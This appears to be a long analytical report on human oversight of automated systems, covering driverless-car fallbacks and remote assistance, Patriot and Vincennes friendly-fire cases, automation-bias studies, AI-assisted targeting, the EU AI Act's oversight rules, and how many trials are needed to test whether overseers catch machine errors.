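A car that could always bring itself to a safe place would no longer depend on the driver for safety. It would be a Level 4 car within its operating limits, and the takeover request would only save its occupants from waiting at the roadside.

The stopping manoeuvre falls short when it leaves the car in a live lane. Suppose 100,000 cars each make 50 takeover requests a year and drivers miss one in a thousand. Drivers would then miss 5,000 requests a year, and if one stop in ten ended in a live lane, 500 cars a year would stop in motorway traffic. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rarely used fallback still has to be good. Improving it may do more for safety than getting drivers to respond half a second faster.

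#### Remote staff

Driverless taxis have no driver to call back, so their operators employ people to help remotely. In *remote driving*, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network connection. In *remote assistance*, the car keeps driving itself, and an employee answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a route.

The difference between a remote driver and a remote assistant matters because of delay. If video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, a car at 130 km/h moves 9 metres before the remote driver sees what has happened. A remote driver who takes over suddenly also has to go through the same steps as someone in the car, but with only screens to look at. A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer, provided the car can wait safely. A taxi in a city usually can, but a car at motorway speed has to deal with the danger first and ask for help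 once it has stopped.

Operators have disclosed little about how remote assistance works in practice. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, wrote online that its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. A Cruise spokesperson told CNBC that one assistant served about 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each question took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 140 a minute, so each car could ask a question roughly every 21 minutes. Cars would actually have to ask less often, because they would face long waits if the staff were always busy.

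Averages of this kind don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. A backlog of requests built up, cars stood waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. An operator therefore needs either enough staff for a citywide emergency or cars that can move out of the way without a reply.

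Remote staff also make mistakes. According to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus's warning signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

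## Keeping judgement in decisions to use force

The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus had one fact to check, but someone who decides on an attack has to judge whether the target is lawful, how much harm to civilians is likely, and whether that harm is excessive for the military gain. Once the attack has begun, they also have to judge whether anything has changed, for example because the soldiers in the building have surrendered or a bus has stopped outside it. Such changes can happen until the weapon hits, so whoever is responsible needs a way to notice them and a way to stop the attack.

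Machines can take part at four steps on the way to an attack:

| Step | What a machine may do | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search images, radar tracks or phone records | What the search is likely to miss or confuse |
| Nominating | Propose a particular person, vehicle or building | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Selecting | Choose which target to attack | Whether an attack is lawful at that place and time |
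| Engaging | Fire the weapon and guide it | Whether to call it off |

Armed forces call software for finding and proposing targets "decision support". A person still approves the attack, so such software is not an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself. Some weapons already in service can do this under set conditions, without anyone approving each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for enemy radars.

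Whether a person decides to fire is important in law, but it may not change the outcome. In 2003, one Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft after its crew decided to fire, and another did so without anyone intending to fire.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war people would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates lower, among aircraft. Hawley recalls that the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage every step.

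The Army came home confident in the Patriot system, although it kept targeting friendly planes on the test range. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that Patriot made such errors at a very high rate in the early 1990s. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) adds that the test results were not incorporated into the crews' training.

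#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. The crew fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men aboard.

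The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes a series of earlier failures:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, most of them irrelevant to Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's device for answering queries had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
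- All coalition aircraft could also answer a second, unencrypted query, but the battery did not have the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The planners who chose the aircraft's route home had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

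The crew followed their rules, and a person decided to fire, but that person had almost no information to check the computer's label against. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the label, even though the battery had been unable to send one of the two questions.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the computer classified it. With a minute and working communications, the crew might have asked another unit about the track, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the symbol and act on it. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

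The crew also needed to know how often the symbol was wrong. US Patriot batteries attacked only 11 targets in the whole war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real, but the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The system looks much more reliable as a share of all coalition sorties, because Patriot shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 batteries watching so many flights probably had millions of chances to make a mistake, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

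#### The F-18

The F-18 was shot down after a director ordered launchers to be readied. Units had put the launchers on standby to get a second look, and the order set off an automatic attack on a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track on the screen to radar interference. The interceptor, a new type that searches for its target with its own sensor at the end of its flight, found the F-18 instead.

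An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the launch crew probably never knew for certain that they had attacked an aircraft. If so, they had no reason to use the control for aborting the missile, even though it worked. The second look also failed, because it depended on one person knowing, under pressure, which mode other units' equipment was in.

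People also made such mistakes when no computer was helping them. In the same war, according to the Defense Science Board, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy battery.

#### The reforms and their limits

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission left too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Requiring approval can therefore lead to deaths as well as prevent them, so the Army needed a better remedy than adding an approval step.

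The Defense Science Board recommended that the military fix the identification system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and give returning aircraft safe corridors. It also recommended connecting air-defence units so that they share one picture of the sky, and giving Patriot's operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and began teaching crews how to question a classification. It also tested a coordination centre at battalion level, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should make these decisions alone. But it barely lengthened training and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. This was a serious omission. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly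 fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else had "atrophied".

When the Army tested the new centre and software a few years later, Hawley found that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The crews had not reached their training goals, so the test does not show how well-prepared crews would have performed. But the Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

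### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airfield used by civilian and military aircraft. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor. The ship's Aegis system had the right data, but the crew concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports. The captain ordered the launch of two missiles, which hit the airliner nine miles away and killed 290 people.

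The crew were under severe stress, and the inquiry faulted one officer for not properly verifying the information he passed to the captain. Because the captain acted on what others told him, a correct altitude on a screen could not help him if it was reported to him wrongly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. By then the captain was apparently treating the aircraft as hostile until proved otherwise.

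Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the shooting as a case of "algorithm aversion", in which people reject machine output that they ought to trust. The newspaper's account of the investigation suggests that the crew misread the data, and people who misread a display may believe they are following it. Evidence that the system is reliable may help a crew that distrusts it, but a crew that misreads it needs a display that makes "climbing" hard to mistake for "descending", and a second person who reads it independently.

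The Patriot crew believed a wrong label, so telling operators to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado. It would not have saved the airliner, because the Vincennes crew failed to take in correct data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that two organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into a crew's work.

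### Who follows the machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to an AI's advice about a military target. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the whole adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers.

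Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds an adviser then gave an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

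Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, experience and familiarity. The predicted chance that people would change their answer after advice from the AI was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate both AI and their own understanding of it, and people who know a lot see its limits.

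This explanation is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. A changed answer counts as reliance on the AI whether the advice was good or bad. In the practice rounds people got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so very few were at the top of the scale for knowledge. The experiment shows who defers to a machine on a task they can barely do, but an experienced operator has more to lose by deferring.

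Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8% of the time and the others 18% in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. The estimate adjusts for the cadets' greater skill at the task. But cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took part three years after the others, so the difference may not be due to military training.

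Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-judged trust. But the "tested" adviser gave random answers, so it was right no more often than the other. If certification is poor, an officer who sensibly relies on it may therefore follow a bad system more readily than someone who ignores it.

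Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds. This figure seems too high, because many of the people counted as rejecting the advice had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 1,592 rejections counted for the general public are about 45% of all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds = 3,510), which suggests that the calculation included every such round.

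### Lavender and the time to check a target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. The officers said it scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. They said the army knew that about a tenth of the system's identifications were wrong. Some described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

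The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

If the officers' figures were right, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 would have been wrong. Checking that the target is a man would not catch a man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept.

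Outsiders cannot settle this without the approval records. But the alternative account is not much more reassuring, because it moves the main decision earlier. A commander who sets the required confidence level also decides roughly how many people will be wrongly listed, before any officer looks at a name. That commander needs to know the error rate and answer for it, and the officers who check individual names need evidence that did not come from the system that produced the list.

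Lavender is a target-support tool on either account, so a rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to it. Yet a person's approval can lose its meaning through repetition. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with an obscure error message. Operators pressed "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

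Other armies are speeding up the same work. Ukraine uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. The US Maven Smart System helps identify targets, and Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of over 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

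An army can use the time that software saves to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention. That may be acceptable where the software has taken over searching and copying, but it is dangerous if people used to notice mistakes while doing that work.

### Limits on what the machine may attack

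Before releasing a weapon, commanders can protect their judgement by limiting what it may do. These limits work even when nobody can watch the weapon, but no single limit is enough.

| Limit | Reason for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A machine can recognise a working radar more reliably than a fighter in civilian clothes | Civilians also use radars and lorries, and an enemy can disguise targets or set up decoys |
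| Area | The commander can find out who and what is there | People move in, and the real target may move out |
| Duration | The commander's information is still fresh | A short limit may expire before the weapon finds anything, which tempts commanders to set a longer one |
| Number of engagements | It stops one error from repeating itself | The first attack may be the wrong one |

Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a missile launcher. If it passes 200 lorries while searching, it will mistake two of them for launchers on average. If the commander restricts it to a tenth of the area, with a tenth of the lorries, the average falls to 0.2. Restricting the types of target also makes a mistake less likely. Limiting the weapon to one attack does little to prevent a first mistaken attack, but it caps the damage at one lorry.

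These calculations require an error rate, which commanders may not have. Wood and Rebera warn that users of an opaque system, whose workings nobody can fully trace, may not know what could cause it to make errors, or therefore which limits to set. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), they argue that experienced people of good character can still use such systems responsibly if they have a minimum knowledge of how the systems work. That minimum has to include where the system fails, because good judgement should make a commander more cautious about unknown faults but cannot reveal them.

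### Helping a person to doubt

When a person approves individual attacks, the display should present the evidence and its uncertainty along with any recommendation, because a recommendation alone encourages agreement. The Patriot crew would have learned more from a screen that distinguished "no reply" from "unable to ask" and showed why the computer had classified the track as a missile. They might then have noticed that a descending aircraft could fit the same description. But evidence takes time to read, and people under stress may misread it, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so showing a few facts that could change the decision is more useful than showing all the computer's data.

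People also need time to doubt, and whether waiting is worth the risk depends on what might be coming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an approaching track is a friendly aircraft, and that waiting half a minute would reveal this in half of such cases. Waiting would save a friendly aircraft 10% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the track is a missile, and the delay may let it through. If losing the battery would be as bad as losing the aircraft, waiting is right as long as it raises a missile's chance of getting through by less than 12.5 percentage points, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1.

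The people who write a crew's firing rules can work out beforehand what the crew cannot work out during an attack. The British inquiry considered the rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles too weak to protect a misidentified aircraft. Moving the battery or switching off its radar can give the crew more time, because self-defence then depends less on an immediate shot, but a radar that is off cannot detect other missiles.

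A control for cancelling an attack is useful only if somebody learns of the mistake in time, has the authority to stop the weapon and can still contact it. In the F-18 case nobody learned of the mistake in time, and a weapon beyond radio range cannot be contacted. Designers can make a weapon abort if it loses contact, but then an enemy can stop every attack by jamming the link. The weapon must also be safe to cancel, because an aborted missile can still cause harm where it lands.

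Crews have to practise doubting the machine's output. In its full report, which Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Exercises can include false tracks, friendly aircraft that do not answer and correct warnings that look implausible. These correct warnings are important because a crew that meets only false alarms may learn to dismiss real ones.

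Seeded errors have two weaknesses. Trainees may learn to recognise the kinds of error their instructor prefers, which would fit Hawley's finding that crews still fail when a test departs from its script. Errors are also far more common in a good exercise than in service, and people miss more of what they rarely see, as Wolfe found in the luggage experiment. A crew that catches nearly every seeded error may therefore do much worse after three uneventful months in service.

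### When nobody can approve each shot

All these measures for operators require time and a working connection, and in some kinds of fighting there is neither. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, the operator can approve only six interceptions, and the other 14 missiles get through. More operators would help only if they had enough information to judge separate tracks in ten seconds. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he warns that operators could also be overwhelmed in such an attack if they trust the system too little and hold it back.

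In such an attack, human judgement belongs in the decision to switch to automatic mode, which should include a time when the system goes back to requiring permission to fire. In 2003 nine ballistic missiles came within Patriot's reach in about 30 days, which was a poor reason to run the system as though it were facing a salvo.

Jamming is a different problem, because it breaks the link between the operator and a weapon that may be attacking people or vehicles. A drone that loses contact can do one of three things:

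- It can give up, which is safest for bystanders but lets the enemy defeat it cheaply.
- It can continue to a target that the operator has already chosen. Some drones in Ukraine use automatic guidance for the last part of the flight in this way.
- It can look for a target of its own.

Jamming is a much better reason for the second design than for the third, though people who argue for autonomous weapons often cite it for the third. Little is likely to change in the 15 seconds a drone still needs to reach a tank that the operator has identified. But if the drone loses contact and then searches a town for half an hour, nobody has judged the attack it eventually makes. The third design may be defensible against warships in an empty sea, where few civilians could be nearby.

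A live approval step is most useful when the approver has time, a real option to refuse and information that the machine lacks. In Wood and Rebera's example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard watching the footage sees that there is no weapon. They also treat judgement as a resource that can run out. An officer asked to approve hundreds of routine interceptions may have little judgement left for the one strike on an apartment block.

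#### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the concept of control with command. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes a fairly simple, closely supervised machine, and so prevents armies from benefiting from more capable ones. Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to carry it out. On this view, a commander would direct a group of robots much like a company of soldiers, without approving each action.

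The proposal describes a real change in the work, since one person cannot steer 50 drones at once. Acting as if they could leads to the kind of nominal oversight that Hawley saw at Patriot consoles. The proposal also places the main judgement before the attack, when there is usually time to think.

But the contrast with control is overstated. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, good limits set in advance can provide meaningful control without a person supervising every action. Mission command also depends on qualities in the subordinate that machines have only in part, if at all. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this when they consider whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, such as mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and answer "yes and no" for several of them.

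A commander and a lieutenant trust each other because they share training and because the lieutenant is personally responsible for obeying the law. The lieutenant understands the purpose of an order and can therefore recognise when carrying it out would defeat that purpose. If the order is to attack a weapons depot and the lieutenant finds a wedding there, the lieutenant can hold fire and report back. A weapon will do the same only if its designers or its commander foresaw that kind of mistake and gave the weapon a way to detect it.

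## Testing whether people can still do their part

An army trains and examines lieutenants for years before it relies on their judgement. Organisations that put a person in charge of a machine often do much less to check whether that person can do the job. They write the duty into a manual or regulation and assume that somebody will perform it.

### Oversight on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on software that makes or informs official decisions. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, or give people rights against such decisions. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to show beforehand that its staff can catch the software's mistakes.

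Green argues that people mostly can't do their part. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges do overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. Explaining the software's output doesn't reliably help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

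Requiring oversight can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. In Green's view, such rules let the people who buy and sell a system shift the blame to its operators.

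Much of this evidence comes from predictions, which are unusually hard to check. A driver who looks up can see a stopped lorry, but a judge cannot see whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Wilson and colleagues describe a review of more than a hundred experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where the person was better than the machine and worsen them where the machine was better. Human oversight can therefore work, but the results vary enough to justify Green's modest demand that nobody count on a person as a safeguard without evidence from that kind of task.

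### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The researchers, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what someone would need in order to do that.

| Condition | What it means | A case where it was missing |
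|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what happens | An operator whose weapon has flown out of radio range |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the remedy | The Patriot crew who could not see the wider air picture |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The drunk driver in Philadelphia |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to prevent the harm | A driver who nudges the wheel only to silence a warning |

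Boredom can undermine self-control, as drink and drugs can. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, even though the watcher has done nothing unusual. An employer can also undermine a person's intentions. For example, an official who has to write a report after every override may let a decision stand that he or she believes is wrong.

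On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for preventing the harm, but an operator who lacks the time or information to do so is not.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough to meet their conditions, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions program require different things. The conditions can help identify why an oversight role might fail, but someone still has to measure how often it fails.

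### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a general legal duty. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

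- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Naming it is better than ignoring it, but making people aware of the bias does little to prevent it. The pilots who obeyed a false fire warning knew better. Green adds that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's reports. The article does not mention tiredness or lack of motivation, which Sterz and colleagues consider just as relevant.

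The Act sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In the cockpit experiments, two people working together missed about as many events as one person alone. Checking separately may work better, because neither person can leave the work to the other, but an agency would have to test that too.

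None of this is in force yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It begins on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

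Even then, Article 14 will hardly apply to cars or weapons. Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products with their own approval systems, including cars, and Article 14 is not among them. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules, but this is a much weaker obligation.

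#### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company complies. An inspector can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they notice and whether they respond correctly.

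Checklists take little effort, but a system can pass one and still fail in use. The driver who crashed in San Antonio had a working brake pedal, a camera that checked his gaze and two recent warnings. Experiments give direct evidence, but they need specialists, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

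They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This would miss the systems that worry Green most, which pass the whole checklist even though nobody catches their errors. It seems better to base the decision on the possible harm. If a missed error could kill someone, the organisation should run the experiment even when the system passes the checklist.

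### A test programme

The organisation should first state the human task precisely enough to tell whether someone has failed it. "The driver supervises the car" is too vague. A usable version is "When the car is travelling at 110 km/h and does not slow down for a stationary vehicle in its lane, the driver brakes or steers in time to avoid it, without hitting anything else." The statement should also include the highest acceptable miss rate, which follows from how often the machine errs and how rare uncaught errors have to be.

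#### What to measure

Measuring only missed errors can hide the harm a reviewer does by reversing correct decisions. Suppose a machine makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer catches nine of them but also reverses 5% of the 990 correct decisions, which is about 50. The review has raised the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 50.

More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong, *m* the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

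*e*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *e*)*f*

If the machine gets 1% of decisions wrong (*e* = 0.01) and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors (*m* = 0.1), the reviewer must wrongly reverse fewer than about 0.9% of correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. This limit gets stricter as the machine gets more accurate. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so testers have to add weights where the harms differ. Braking for no reason is usually less harmful than hitting a stopped car, but wrongly holding fire and wrongly firing may both lead to deaths.

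An official who overrides the machine at random would look conscientious but, as the calculation shows, make the results worse. Some of the guidance that Green reviewed is therefore mistaken in treating frequent disagreement with the machine as a sign of real oversight.

Testers should report the share of people who act within the time available, not the average reaction time. They should also record how well people act, for example the speed at impact, how steadily they steer, or whether an officer who doubted a target asked for the right additional information. To learn whether the person adds anything, testers should run the same cases with the machine alone and, where possible, with the person alone.

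#### Whom to test, and when

Test drivers should be ordinary owners who have used the system for weeks or months, not alert volunteers on their first day. The Volvo drivers whom IIHS followed became much less attentive over their month with partial automation, so a manufacturer that tested them in the first week would have overestimated their attention in the fourth. Test drivers should also have their usual distractions, because complacency in the laboratory largely disappeared when people's only task was to watch the machine.

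Green proposes testing the software first in quick online experiments with members of the public, then in a laboratory with professionals, and adopting it only if both go well. This is a sensible way to compare screen designs cheaply. But neither stage shows what people do after half a year, so the monitoring that Green recommends after adoption is at least as important as these tests.

#### Failures without warning

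The tester then makes the machine fail when the person does not expect it. The first failure each person faces is the most informative, because it changes how they behave afterwards. In the takeover experiments whose results Zhang and colleagues combined, people responded a full second faster the second time.

Nobody can ethically stage a real collision to test a driver, but there are safer ways to do it. On a test track, the obstacle can be made of foam. On the road, a car could appear not to respond to a slower vehicle while a hidden backup is ready to brake. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener reports them. An air-defence unit can run a similar test with false tracks, provided that nobody can launch a real missile at one.

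The failures used in tests should be varied and rare, as in military exercises, or people will learn what to look for. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible failure of an AI agent beforehand, because developers build agents to work out their own steps. Testers can therefore only sample the possible failures, and should keep adding new ones from real incidents.

#### Repeating the test in service

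Test results go out of date. Langer and colleagues ask whether to retest people after each software update or change of staff. An organisation should usually retest after an update that makes the machine noticeably more reliable, because such an update gives people less to do, even though it seems the least worrying kind. Between tests, the organisation can track how often people intervene and how long they spend on each check. It should be wary of any measure that people can satisfy by habit, as Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel.

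### How many trials are enough

Suppose that every person in a test catches the error. The true miss rate may still be above zero, since a small test can easily contain no misses by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

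| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 60 | 95 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good system may still fail the test. If drivers really miss 0.05% of errors, half the permitted 0.1%, 3,000 trials will contain 1.5 misses on average, and the chance of no misses is only about 22%.

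The trials also have to be independent. Thirty drivers who each face 100 failures do not provide 3,000 independent trials, because each driver has the same habits throughout and becomes suspicious after the first failure. The cleanest design gives each driver one unexpected failure, so 3,000 trials require 3,000 drivers.

A short simulator study cannot establish a miss rate of 0.1%, however many volunteers take part. If 3,000 people each supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes and all of them braked in time, the result would apply only to people who had supervised for that long and knew that researchers were watching. It would show little about owners who have gone months without seeing the car make a mistake.

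In a more realistic test, a manufacturer would lend each person a car for a month and stage one failure at the end. With 100 cars, it could test 300 people in three months and support a claim of a 1% miss rate. Testing 3,000 people would take two and a half years, and the software would change many times in that period. Claims about much rarer misses therefore have to rest mainly on records from cars in service.

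Small tests are much better at showing that a design is unsafe than that it is safe. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 39%, which rules out a collision rate of only a few per cent under those conditions. A regulator could use tests of this size to reject unsafe designs early and cheaply.

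Armed forces are more limited because they have fewer crews to test. Suppose one crew from each of the 60 or so Patriot batteries in the 2003 war had faced an unannounced friendly aircraft in an exercise, and all had held fire. The result still could not have ruled out an error rate as high as 5%, which would have been worrying with so many friendly flights overhead.

### The tests that exist

Existing tests of supervised driving mostly examine the car. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. Of 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, including Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It rated two marginal and one, Teammate on the Lexus LS, acceptable.

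To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give several kinds of warning in quick succession, and slow the car if the driver does not respond. The driver has to start or confirm every lane change. The system must also refuse to work if the driver unfastens the seat belt or switches off emergency braking. BlueCruise did not meet this last condition. The ratings appeared nine days after the Philadelphia crash.

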